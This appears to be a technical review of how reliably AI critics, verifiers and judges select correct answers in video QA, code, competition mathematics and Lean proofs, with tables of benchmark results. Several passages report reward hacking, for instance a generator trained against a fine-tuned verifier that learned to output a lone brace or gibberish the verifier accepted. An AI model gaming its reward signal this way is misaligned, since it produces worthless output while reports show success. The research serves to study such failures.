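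The experiments used multiple-choice questions about long videos. Qwen3.5-27B wrote eight answers to each question, and a prompted judge watched the video again and chose one. On Video-Holmes, a benchmark of 1,837 questions that require reasoning about a story, a random candidate was correct 55.6% of the time and a majority vote 58.9%. Perfect selection would have been correct 78.8% of the time.

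| Prompted judge | Alone | With candidates | Gain from candidates | Compared with majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 32.5% | 51.8% | +19.3 | −7.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | 62.0% | +7.9 | +3.1 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 59.4% | 61.9% | +2.5 | +2.8 |

The weakest judge gained the most from the candidates, but only because they were far better than its own answers. It chose among them less accurately than a random pick would have. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result, with 28% of the possible gain.

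The judges could also give an answer that appeared in none of the candidates, and ordinary scoring counts such an answer as a successful selection if it is correct. The study therefore repeated the scoring, counting only answers that appeared in the candidates. Under this stricter scoring, the best judge's lead over the majority vote on Video-Holmes was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

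On TempCompass, a benchmark about the order and timing of events, choosing among candidates with Muse Spark gave 87.2% accuracy, compared with 79.2% for a majority vote. This gain is not strong evidence of good selection, because Muse Spark scored about one point higher when it answered without seeing the candidates. Using it alone would also have taken less computation.

The same check would be useful for text critics that solve a problem before judging answers to it, as RM-R1 does with reasoning requests. Even if such a critic achieves a high share of the possible gain on problems it can solve, it may not be able to choose among answers to problems it can't solve.

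## How reliable critics are in code

Code is a good domain for critics because the test suites that label their training examples can also grade the critics' judgments, without relying on a person's or another model's opinion.

In programming contests, a system can choose among candidate programs by running tests, without a critic. But much ordinary software has no tests for the change in question, and the tests that exist may be poor. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, point out that tests taken from real projects are often too specific, and some are unrelated to the problem the programmer was asked to fix. Running them also requires a working copy of the project and everything it depends on. Even good tests can't rank two programs that both pass. A critic needs only the text, so developers hope to train critics on problems that have good tests and use them on problems that don't.

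### Training code critics by reinforcement learning

*Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) trained critics to find the one correct program in a list of two to five. Language models wrote the programs in Python, C++ and Java to solve contest problems. In each of the 50,000 training lists, one program passed every test and the others passed no more than half. The critic reasoned about the list and then named a program. Training used GRPO, with a reward of 1 for the right choice, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a verdict in the wrong format.

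The researchers then removed one ingredient at a time, at three model sizes. To remove long reasoning, they started from a model that had not learned to reason at length and cut its token limit from about 16,000 to 4,000. To remove learning from mistakes, they trained the critic only on its correct judgments. To remove fresh judgments, they used DPO on a fixed dataset. The table shows average accuracy on four test sets, where a random choice scores 32.1%.

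| Training | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reinforcement learning | 44.4% | 65.1% | 80.5% |
| Without long reasoning | 35.4% | 50.1% | 54.3% |
| Without learning from mistakes | 32.3% | 52.7% | 67.2% |
| Without fresh judgments (DPO) | 21.1% | 55.9% | 73.9% |
| Supervised (no mistakes, no fresh judgments) | 18.7% | 39.9% | 58.6% |

Training on fresh judgments mattered most for the smallest critic, and long reasoning for the largest. The smallest DPO critic scored below chance because only 43% of its outputs contained a readable verdict. At 14 billion parameters, DPO scored 6.6 points lower than training on fresh judgments but used about a fifth as much compute per step, so it may be the better choice. Long reasoning is harder to give up at that size, since doubling the limit from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens raised accuracy from 68.9% to 80.5%.

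The four test sets differ in difficulty. The full 14-billion-parameter critic was right 88.0% of the time on lists like those in training and 83.7% when stronger models had written the programs. It also scored 83.7% when the researchers had edited the programs to exploit known biases of model judges, so that wrong programs looked better and correct ones looked worse. But when the wrong programs passed 70% to 90% of the tests, its accuracy fell to 66.8%, and the DPO critic, which takes less compute, did just as well (67.6%). These near misses are probably the most relevant case for a strong generator, whose mistakes tend to be small.

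Venkatkrishna and colleagues also used the critics for best-of-N selection. A 7-billion-parameter generator wrote 16 programs for each of 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems. A random pick was correct 15.6% of the time, and perfect selection would have reached 26.2%.

| Critic | Correct program chosen | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, full training | 19.9% | 41% |
| 7B, full training | 22.8% | 68% |
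| 14B, full training | 24.8% | 87% |
| 14B, without fresh judgments (DPO) | 23.8% | 77% |
| 14B, without long reasoning | 18.6% | 28% |

The range from random to perfect is only 10.5 points, so some of the smaller differences are noise. The benefit of long reasoning at 14 billion parameters is too large to be noise.

An 87% share is very high, but the conditions favored the critic. The problems resembled those in training, and the critic had twice as many parameters as the generator. It may have solved some problems itself and then looked for the matching program. The comparison in *Selecting or Solving?* would show whether it did. The critic was also told in training that every list contained exactly one correct program, so it never learned to reject a whole list. On about 74% of the LiveCodeBench problems, none of the 16 programs was correct, and a critic trained this way would still choose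 one.

### Choosing among software agents' attempts

Contest programs are short and self-contained. The standard test of larger tasks is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from real software projects. An agent reads the project's files, edits them, runs commands and submits a patch. The issue counts as resolved if the patch passes the benchmark's tests. Each candidate consists of a patch and a long record of how the agent produced it. The critics described here learned to judge these records by supervised training, not reinforcement learning, so the results for contest programs don't show how these critics would behave.

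*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of choosing among 26 attempts by a 32-billion-parameter agent. The first was a critic that read each attempt's record and patch and predicted "yes" or "no", with the probability of "yes" as its score. The second was a model trained to write new tests for each issue, which ranked the patches by how many tests they passed. Each method stopped improving at around 43%, compared with 34.4% for a single attempt. Together they reached 51.0%. The combined method keeps the patches with the highest critic scores, removes those that break the project's existing tests, and ranks the rest by the new tests, using the critic's score to break ties.

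Combining the critic with new tests works because they fail in different ways. For most issues, fewer than 20% of the tests distinguished the best correct patches from the best incorrect ones, which left many ties. On a few issues, up to 10% of the tests passed incorrect patches and failed correct ones. The critic can separate tied patches, but the agent's own commentary can mislead it. In one case it accepted an incorrect patch, and its attention was highest on the agent's statements that the fix worked.

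In Jain and colleagues' measurements, the critic seems to rely less heavily on such commentary than they conclude. Training a critic without the commentary lowered its result from 42.8% to 41.4%, while training it on the patch alone lowered the result to 37.6%. Most of the record's value therefore came from the agent's actions and their results, which are legitimate evidence about a patch.

OpenHands, which develops an open-source coding agent, has released several critics. *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* (Wang, 2025) describes one that scores every step of an attempt. The last step is labeled 1 if the patch passes the tests and 0 if it fails, and each earlier step's label is 0.99 times the next one's. An action 100 steps before the end of a successful attempt is therefore labeled $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. This rule comes from reinforcement learning,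 but the critic only learns to predict the labels and isn't rewarded for its judgments. OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) presents a newer critic, trained on records of real use. Its selection result covers only issues where some of the agent's attempts succeeded and others failed, so perfect selection would score 100% by definition.

| Method | Attempts | Single attempt | Selected | Perfect selection | Share of the possible gain |
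|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, critic only | 26 | 34.4% | 42.8% | 64.4% | 28% |
| Jain and colleagues, new tests only | 26 | 34.4% | 43.7% | 64.4% | 31% |
| Jain and colleagues, combined | 26 | 34.4% | 51.0% | 64.4% | 55% |
| Wang | 5 | 60.6% | 66.4% | – | At least 15% |
| Shum and colleagues, Qwen3-Coder-Flash | 32 | 51.6% | 62.0% | – | At least 21% |
| Shum and colleagues, Qwen3-Coder-Max | 32 | 67.0% | 74.6% | – | At least 23% |
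| OpenHands, mixed outcomes only | 8 | 57.9% | 73.8% | 100% | 38% |

The minimum shares are calculated as if perfect selection would resolve every issue. The true shares are higher, because every attempt fails on some issues. Even so, where the share is known, the critics that worked without new tests seem to fall well short of the 87% on contest problems.

A critic can also reduce the number of attempts needed. OpenHands tested accepting the first attempt whose score passed a threshold. This took 1.35 attempts on average and beat a random pick by 17.7 points, compared with 15.9 points for scoring all eight attempts and keeping the best.

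Critics for agents can become outdated quickly. Shum and colleagues tested two older critics on 32 attempts per issue by Qwen3-Coder-Max. The attempts these critics selected resolved 65.4% and 66.2% of the issues, slightly less than the 67.0% resolved by a single attempt. One likely reason is the length of the attempts. In a separate experiment, a critic limited to 32,000 tokens could read only 12.5% of the attempts, and its selections resolved 67.4% of issues. With a limit of 256,000 tokens, it could read them all, and its selections resolved 74.4%. Critics trained on fewer than 5,000 attempts could also choose worse as the number of candidates grew, because a single high score for an unfamiliar bad attempt was enough for it to be selected.

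A critic's overall accuracy can exaggerate how well it chooses among attempts. A common measure is AUC, the chance that a random successful attempt scores higher than a random failed one. Guessing gives 0.5. Iyengar found that the *R2E-Gym* critic had an AUC of 0.79 across all issues but 0.75 within a single issue. The critic gave higher scores to attempts at easy issues, which raises the overall AUC but doesn't help it choose among attempts at the same issue.

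### OpenAI's code reviewer

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a critic that comments on code for people, which OpenAI trained as part of its coding models GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The paper does not name the training algorithm, so this reviewer can't be counted as evidence for or against reinforcement learning. Unlike CriticGPT, it can read the whole project and run code. In tests, GPT-5 without training as a reviewer found more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms when given this access, and training improved the results further.

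OpenAI chose to miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. The aim is to make comments with a high value of

$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{checking}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

Suppose catching a bug saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 5, and a false alarm does damage equivalent to losing another 15. A comment with probability $p$ of being correct is worth making if $60p - 5 - 15(1-p) > 0$, so $p$ must exceed about 27%. A comment that saves only two minutes by catching a typo isn't worth making even if it is certain to be correct.

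Developers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The rate was 46% for comments on code changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 53% for comments on those written by people. These rates are encouraging, but they measure usefulness only roughly, because a developer may make a harmless change to satisfy the reviewer or ignore a correct comment about something minor. They also don't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed.

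Trębacz and colleagues studied missed bugs separately, using bugs that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. Even with far fewer tokens than the generator had used, the newer reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs. It found fewer of the known bugs in Codex's code than in human code, and cutting its reasoning budget hurt its performance more on Codex's code. This could be partly because the reviewer and Codex are the same underlying model and overlook the same bugs, but the two kinds of code may also differ in difficulty. The test can't detect bugs that both the earlier and newer reviewers overlook.

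These priorities would be wrong for choosing among candidates. A system that treated a lack of comments as approval would wrongly accept code with any bug the reviewer was too unsure to mention. With sixteen candidates, wrongly rejecting a good one does little harm because others may remain, so a stricter critic is usually better. Trębacz and colleagues similarly distinguish the reviewer from the automatic checks used in training Codex, which are allowed to be oversensitive. Developers can adjust the reviewer with written instructions. OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* recommends the later GPT-5.5 for building such a reviewer, with a prompt that directs it to problems such as incorrect behavior and poor performance.

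### How far tests can be trusted

All the scores for selected programs and patches depend on tests, and incorrect programs can pass them. A calendar program may pass twenty tests and still fail when a booking runs past midnight, if none of the tests includes such a booking.

In 2024, *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* reported that on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks, models that solved more tasks also had a higher false acceptance rate, the share of their wrong programs that passed the original tests. Iyengar reanalyzed the published data in 2026, using much larger test suites as the ground truth. On HumanEval, the false acceptance rate rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early chatbot, to 31% for GPT-4o, and the rank correlation between solve rate and false acceptance rate was 0.97 across 17 models. On MBPP, the correlation was 0.95 across ten models,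 and on CodeContests, three generators ranked in the same order on both measures. This is probably because a strong model's mistakes involve rare cases, which a small test suite is also likely to omit.

A higher false acceptance rate doesn't necessarily make the selected programs worse, because a stronger generator also writes fewer wrong programs. To compare the two effects, the table applies the success formula from the previous section to Iyengar's false acceptance rates and invented solve rates. It assumes that the original tests accept every correct program, since the larger suites include those tests.

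| Generator and problem | Solve rate | False acceptance rate | Ceiling on success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak generator, typical problem | 20% | 1.5% | 94% |
| Strong generator, typical problem | 85% | 31% | 95% |
| Strong generator, hard problem | 20% | 31% | 45% |

On typical problems the two effects roughly cancel. The danger is on hard problems, where a strong generator is often wrong and its wrong programs still pass the tests. People are also most likely to sample many candidates on these problems.

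Judges that give scores may accept wrong answers more often when they come from a stronger model, but a better threshold may remove this effect. Iyengar tested 19 reward models on mathematics answers from two Llama models. At a fixed threshold, 16 showed the effect. After Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 did, about as many as chance would produce. A pass-or-fail test suite has no threshold to adjust, so the remedy is to write more tests.

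Larger benchmarks have errors too. In *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI estimates that the benchmark of that name has an error rate of 5–10%, even though 93 software developers helped to check it, with three people reviewing each issue. Iyengar counted 26 of the benchmark's 500 issues that none of 175 submitted systems had resolved. Some of these may be very difficult, and others may have tests that reject correct patches.

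Faulty tests distort how critics are graded as well as how they are trained. If a wrong patch passes the tests, a critic that rejects it is marked wrong. Shum and colleagues removed issues from the training data if every attempt at them had failed. This helps with tests that are too strict but not with tests that are too lenient. Venkatkrishna and colleagues kept only contest problems whose tests had correctly classified more than 90% of the correct submissions and more than 90% of the incorrect ones. But those submissions came from the contest site's users, and the tests may be worse at catching language models' mistakes.

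### What tests leave out

A correct program can still be poorly written. The calendar program could pass a perfect test suite but duplicate a function the project already has, or be too tangled to change safely. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tries to capture the differences in quality that tests miss when training a software agent. It groups attempts by their test results and prompts the agent's own model to compare attempts within each group. Every passing attempt still gets a higher reward than every failing one, so the model's comparisons only affect the order within a group.

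Developers' decisions about whether to keep code provide another source of labels. OpenHands trained its newer critic to predict whether the project accepted the agent's change and how much of the agent's code survived in the final version. Only about 6% of the records had the first label and 4% the second, so the critic also learned to predict 24 features of the agent's behavior, such as misunderstanding the request or changing more than the user asked for. Nearly every record had labels for these features.

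*A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) found that critics trained only on benchmark data had an AUC of 0.45 to 0.48 on real outcomes, no better than guessing. Training on acceptance raised the AUC to 0.58, and training on survival raised it to 0.69. The last two figures aren't directly comparable because each critic was tested on the outcome it had learned to predict. Acceptance may be harder to predict, since it can depend on whether a reviewer is available.

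The benchmark-trained critics had learned to predict whether code passes tests, but this barely helped them predict whether developers would keep it. Survival is also a rough measure of quality, since developers may delete good code because their plans changed or keep bad code because nobody examined it closely.

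## How reliable critics are in mathematics

The mathematics being judged may be a final answer that software can compare with a known one, a proof in ordinary language that someone has to read, or a proof in Lean that a program checks.

Critics matter most for proofs in ordinary language. No program can check these proofs directly, and a majority vote can't choose among sixteen proofs of the same theorem, because they all reach the same conclusion and differ only in whether the argument is valid.

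### Comparing final answers

A program that compares answers as text will reject a correct answer that is written differently from the expected one, such as 0.5π instead of 90° for an angle, or "180 minutes" instead of "3 hours". Rule-based verifiers handle such cases with hand-written rules. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular ones. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but on average they rejected 14% of the correct answers. They rejected a larger share on difficult problems and when the generator was stronger. On a set of general science questions, one of them rejected more than half of the correct answers.

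A language model can recognize equivalent answers that no rule covers. Huang and colleagues therefore built hybrids in which a model reconsiders every answer that the rules reject. The table shows how well four models judged those rejected answers when given the known answer. The last two columns show how often each model accepted a fake answer, either a persuasive opening phrase or a meaningless symbol.

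| Verifier | Training as a verifier | Accepted answers that were correct | Correct answers accepted | Fooled by a phrase | Fooled by a symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | None (prompted) | 68% | 49% | 21.7% | 23.6% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | Fine-tuned from the model above | 73% | 62% | 35.0% | 29.5% |
| general-verifier, 1.5B | Fine-tuned | 90% | 86% | 22.1% | 5.9% |
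| xVerify-3B | Fine-tuned to give only a verdict | 90% | 78% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Huang and colleagues made the second verifier themselves by rejection fine-tuning, a supervised method that trains a model on its own successful outputs. It was more accurate than the model it came from, but it was a worse source of rewards. A 7-billion-parameter generator trained with GRPO averaged 55.0% on six mathematics benchmarks when the rules alone supplied the rewards. Adding the prompted model raised this to 57.3%. Adding the fine-tuned one raised it to only 55.6% at best, and after about 450 training steps the generator began to collapse. Its rewards jumped, while GPT-4o judged fewer of its answers correct. The generator had learned to output a single opening brace or a long stretch of gibberish, which the verifier accepted.

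xVerify-3B was the hardest verifier to fool, so training a verifier does not always make it fragile. The rewards it gave stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout the training run. Huang and colleagues suggest that xVerify is robust because it gives its verdict directly, while the others first write out reasoning that a misleading answer can steer. Results on the fixed tests were a poor predictor of what happened in training. The prompted model accepted almost a quarter of the meaningless symbols, yet the generator never exploited this weakness, perhaps because it was not capable enough to discover it.

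*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey, reports that model-based verifiers usually err on the side of accepting answers. On MATH-500, one language model verifier produced 33.6% false positives (wrong answers accepted) and 16.2% false negatives (correct answers rejected). In another test, a reward model called AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

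### How DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to judge proofs

A correct final answer can follow from bad reasoning, and a proof may have no final answer at all. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, therefore used reinforcement learning to train a critic that reads whole proofs, with no reference solution. They collected 17,503 problems from mathematics contests and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs and revise them several times. Mathematicians then scored a sample of the proofs on a three-point scale:

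- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a proof that is sound overall but has minor errors or omits details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap

The critic writes an analysis that lists any faults and ends with a score $s'$. If the experts' score is $s$, the reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times \left(1 - |s' - s|\right)$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if a program can read the output and 0 otherwise. A critic that gives 0.5 to a worthless proof earns half the reward, and one that gives it 1 earns nothing.

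Like other rewards for correct verdicts, this one doesn't depend on which faults the critic lists. The critic earns the full reward for giving 0 to a proof that assumes its own conclusion, even if the fault it lists is a division by zero that the proof doesn't contain. Shao and colleagues saw this as a serious weakness.

#### Checking the criticism

Their solution was a second model, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the faults in an analysis exist and whether they justify the score. Experts rated a set of the critic's analyses 0, 0.5 or 1, and reinforcement learning trained the meta-verifier to match these ratings. Its rating then became a third factor in the critic's reward:

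$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \times \left(1 - |s' - s|\right) \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

The critic that invented a division by zero now receives no reward if the meta-verifier detects the error. This resembles the product of two rewards that Wang and colleagues used for preferences, except that the meta-verifier examines the criticism directly, without comparing it with an expert's list of reasons.

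With the new reward, the average quality of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores for proofs were as accurate as before. But these quality ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the critic had been trained to get high ratings from it, so experts might have found a smaller improvement.

The critic then supplied rewards for a generator. Shao and colleagues had noticed that a generator asked to assess its own proof tended to call it correct, even when the critic easily found flaws. They therefore made it write a self-assessment after each proof and rewarded both:

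$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times \left(0.76\, R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\, R_{\text{self}}\right)$$

$R_{\text{proof}}$ is the critic's score for the proof. $R_{\text{self}}$ is the closeness of the generator's own score to the critic's, multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating of the self-assessment. A worthless proof gets 0 if the self-assessment rates it as perfect, but can get 0.24 if the self-assessment rates it as worthless and explains why. A perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment gets 1.

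#### Labeling new proofs automatically

As the generator improved, its errors became harder for people to find, and the critic needed new labeled proofs to keep up. Shao and colleagues automated the labeling in three steps:

1. The critic analyzes each proof $n$ times.
2. For every analysis that reports a fault, the meta-verifier makes $m$ assessments. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
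3. If at least $k$ valid analyses give the proof its lowest score, that score becomes the label. If no analysis contains a confirmed fault, the label is 1. Any other proof goes to human experts or is thrown out.

The method relies on the observations that a larger set of analyses is more likely to include one that finds a real fault, and that confirming a fault is easier than finding it. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human labelers. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but give no figure. If the critic never noticed a fault, the label would still be 1, and the next critic would learn to accept that fault.

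#### Searching with 64 proofs and 64 checks

For the hardest problems, the final generator both wrote and checked the proofs. It began with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times, producing an analysis each time. In each round, the system kept the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and paired each with eight of its analyses, preferring those that reported faults. The generator wrote one revision for each pair, adding 512 proofs to the pool. The search ended when a proof passed all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds.

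Because a proof must pass all 64 checks, a single invented fault is enough to reject a correct one. If the model raised a false objection in only 1% of its checks of a correct proof, and the checks were independent, the proof would pass all 64 only 53% of the time ($0.99^{64}$). A real fault that the model detected in 5% of its checks would go undetected in all 64 about 4% of the time. Both figures are rough because the checks come from one model and are not really independent. A fault that the model can't detect will pass any number of checks.

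The search fully solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). On the 2024 Putnam competition for American and Canadian undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, but DeepSeek's own models graded several of the other results:

| Result | Graded by |
|---|---|
| IMO 2025: 5 of 6 problems solved | Experts |
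| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024: 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another | Experts |
| Putnam 2024: 118/120 | Experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems: ahead of Google's DeepThink on the basic half, competitive on the advanced half | Experts |
| 91 problems at the level of a Chinese national contest: ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with a single attempt | Its own verifier, 8 votes per proof |
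| IMO Shortlist 2024: better proofs after repeated revision | Its own verifier, 32 votes per proof |
| Quality of criticism: 0.85 to 0.96 | Its own meta-verifier |

The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is the least reliable. DeepSeek's generator had trained on this verifier's scores and the other two models had not, so it may have learned to write proofs that the verifier rates highly.

The expert-graded results are much stronger evidence, but they measure the whole system. Without a comparison with a random pick from the same proofs, they don't show how much of the success came from the critic's choices. Shao and colleagues do report that every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks, and that on the others the model usually identified the real faults in its own proof. Across 24 competition problems, this is a good sign that proofs the model accepted were more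 likely to be correct than those it rejected.

### How often judges accept flawed proofs

Independent tests compare judges with human experts, who also make mistakes. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), people labeled thousands of model-written proofs as correct or incorrect and explained each decision. They marked their judgment as uncertain for less than 3% of the proofs. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the labelers were right 90.4% of the time. A prompted GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the labels 87.7% of the time, so this benchmark can do little to show which of two strong judges is better.

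A rule that uses no mathematics can also score well on this test. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote one that marked a proof incorrect if the problem contained the word "triangle", and otherwise marked it correct only if the proof contained a row of three dashes. This rule was right 65.1% of the time, compared with 61.4% for a prompted GPT-4.1. It worked because models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, often separate sections with dashes.

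#### Stricter without being better at mathematics

Mahdavi and colleagues suspected that reinforcement learning might teach a critic similar shortcuts. They trained a 30-billion-parameter critic on the Open Proof Corpus with rewards for correct verdicts, then tested it on two sets. One contained 204 competition proofs that people had graded. The other contained solutions to hard problems with numerical answers, half of them correct, so accepting at random would give a precision of 50%. (Precision is the share of accepted solutions that are correct.)

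| Critic | Precision on proofs | Correct proofs accepted | Precision on final answers | Correct final answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, ordinary instructions | 22.9% | 100.0% | 60.4% | 67.4% |
| Prompted, strict instructions | 57.6% | 87.1% | 64.9% | 15.5% |
| Trained by RL, ordinary instructions | 54.0% | 94.6% | 62.6% | 17.2% |

Training more than doubled precision on proofs. On final answers, it raised precision by only about two points, which is within the noise, and the critic accepted far fewer correct solutions. Mahdavi and colleagues conclude that the critic had mostly learned to reject proofs with missing justifications, not to follow the mathematics better. The second row supports this, because strict instructions gave much the same result without training. But a missing justification is a real fault in a proof, so some of the improvement is genuine.

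They also asked a prompted GPT-5 to judge 48 proofs of two very hard olympiad problems. All 48 were wrong, but GPT-5 accepted seven, a false acceptance rate of 15%. Although it judged 85% of the proofs correctly, a system that picked a proof it accepted would have been wrong every time. Neither taking a majority of five judgments nor showing GPT-5 a correct solution fixed this.

#### University-level proofs

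Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, collected 888 model-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral-level problems, with experts' verdicts and explanations. They chose proofs on which a model's repeated judgments had disagreed, so critics probably make more errors on them than on ordinary proofs. They also used GRPO to train critics from Intern-S2-Preview, a 35-billion-parameter model, and tested them on 94 proofs held back from training. The last column gives the ratio $t/f$ from the success formula, which is the factor by which a critic's acceptance multiplies the odds that a proof is valid.

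| Judge | Proofs | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted | $t/f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, prompted | 888 | 78.9% | 26.7% | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, prompted | 888 | 78.1% | 29.4% | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | 888 | 94.0% | 51.0% | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted | 888 | 96.4% | 62.1% | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.5, prompted | 94 | 63.2% | 20.0% | 3.2 |
| Intern-S2-Preview, prompted | 94 | 76.1% | 48.4% | 1.6 |
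| Intern-S2-Preview, RL on verdicts | 94 | 65.5% | 32.7% | 2.0 |
| Intern-S2-Preview, RL on verdicts and reasons | 94 | 66.1% | 27.9% | 2.4 |
| Same, with more data and eight checks | 94 | 79.4% | 15.0% | 5.3 |

If 30% of the candidate proofs were valid, picking one that Claude Opus 4.8 accepted would give a valid proof about 40% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-5.5 and 69% for the best trained critic.

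Rewarding reasons as well as verdicts improved results by a few points, which on 94 proofs could be chance. The larger improvement came from the additional training data, which included flawed proofs that models had repaired using experts' suggestions, and from accepting a proof only if all eight checks accepted it. The eight checks alone cut false acceptance from 23.0% to 15.0% and lowered true acceptance by only 2 points. If the checks had been independent, a critic that accepts 81.4% of valid proofs would have accepted 19% of them eight times in a row. Repeated checks by one critic therefore mostly agree, which also limits what 64 checks can add in DeepSeek's search. Kong and colleagues' critic may also have been trained on other proofs of the same test problems, in which case its lead over GPT-5.5 would be smaller on new problems.

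A judge can reject an invalid proof for the wrong reason. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs. Another model compared its explanations with the experts' and found that they matched well enough for only 55.1% of the invalid proofs, so about a quarter of the correct rejections had poor explanations. GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 valid proofs, nearly always because it treated a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a serious error.

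Across eleven models, those that wrote better proofs were also better at rejecting invalid ones (a rank correlation of 0.78). Proof-writing ability was only weakly correlated with overall judging ability (0.21), partly because some models that wrote good proofs were too strict as judges.

#### Partial credit and reference solutions

Olympiad graders score proofs from 0 to 7, which is harder than judging them valid or invalid. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They measured agreement by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and penalizes large disagreements most. Two human experts reached 0.76 with each other. Prompted models stayed below 0.70 even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the best reached only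 0.53 without them. Several models graded too generously. Gemini 3 Pro gave about 1.4 points too many on average, even with the marking scheme.

Giving a proof a simple pass or fail grade is easier when a reference solution exists. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that a cheap prompted judge is good enough in that case. This helps with running benchmarks, but not with choosing among proofs of an unsolved problem, which has no reference solution.

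#### Research-level proofs

On research-level proofs, a judge's accuracy depends heavily on the procedure it follows. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), judges asked only for a verdict missed the flaws in ten invalid proofs. A procedure that strictly checked every step caught all ten and accepted eight of eleven valid proofs. It wrongly rejected one of the other three because it read a definition literally. The definition allowed zeros on the diagonal of a matrix, while the human expert followed the usual convention that excludes them. Mahdavi and colleagues had earlier found that step-by-step judging of competition proofs rejected so many correct ones that overall accuracy fell.

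The verifier in *QED* (2026), a system that writes proofs for open research problems, has the best record. The verifier, a prompted GPT-5.5, checked 214 candidate proofs from 18 projects and accepted 17, and experts in each field accepted all 17. With so few acceptances, the true share of accepted proofs that are correct could be as low as about 84%, at 95% confidence. The result also doesn't show how many of the 197 rejected candidates were correct. For research, however, missing some valid proofs may be acceptable if it avoids wasting experts' time.

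### Proofs that a program checks

A proof in Lean avoids most of these problems. Lean's kernel, a small program that checks each step against fixed logical rules, should never accept an invalid proof, so the false acceptance rate $f$ is effectively zero. The ceiling in the success formula then rises to 100%, and only coverage limits the system.

This became much more important in 2026, when several major AI proofs came with Lean versions. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long, far more than any referee could read. The next day, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct, based on four criteria:

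1. The formal statement of the hypothesis says what mathematicians mean by it.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement.
4. Independent proof checkers accept the proof.

Programs can settle the last three. Sutherland (2026) logged many of the checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 modules compiled, and two independently written kernels accepted the full proof. The main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. That check matters because anyone can "prove" a theorem in Lean by adding an axiom that asserts it.

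A program can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but checking the first criterion, whether the statement expresses the intended idea, requires a reader. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but by mistake writes "every even prime greater than 2". There are no such numbers, so the statement is trivially true, and Lean would accept a one-line proof of it.

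For the Riemann hypothesis, people had done this work in advance. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had published a formal statement as part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library, more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. Experts had also examined it. Alpöge's release also covers a generalization to related functions called Dirichlet L-functions, but the statements for that came from the release itself, as Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* points out. Two of them concern only zeros whose real part is strictly greater than 0. Some of these functions have zeros with real part exactly 0, so writing "at least 0" would have made the statements false. A reader has to notice such details, but only has to read about twenty lines instead of 17 million.

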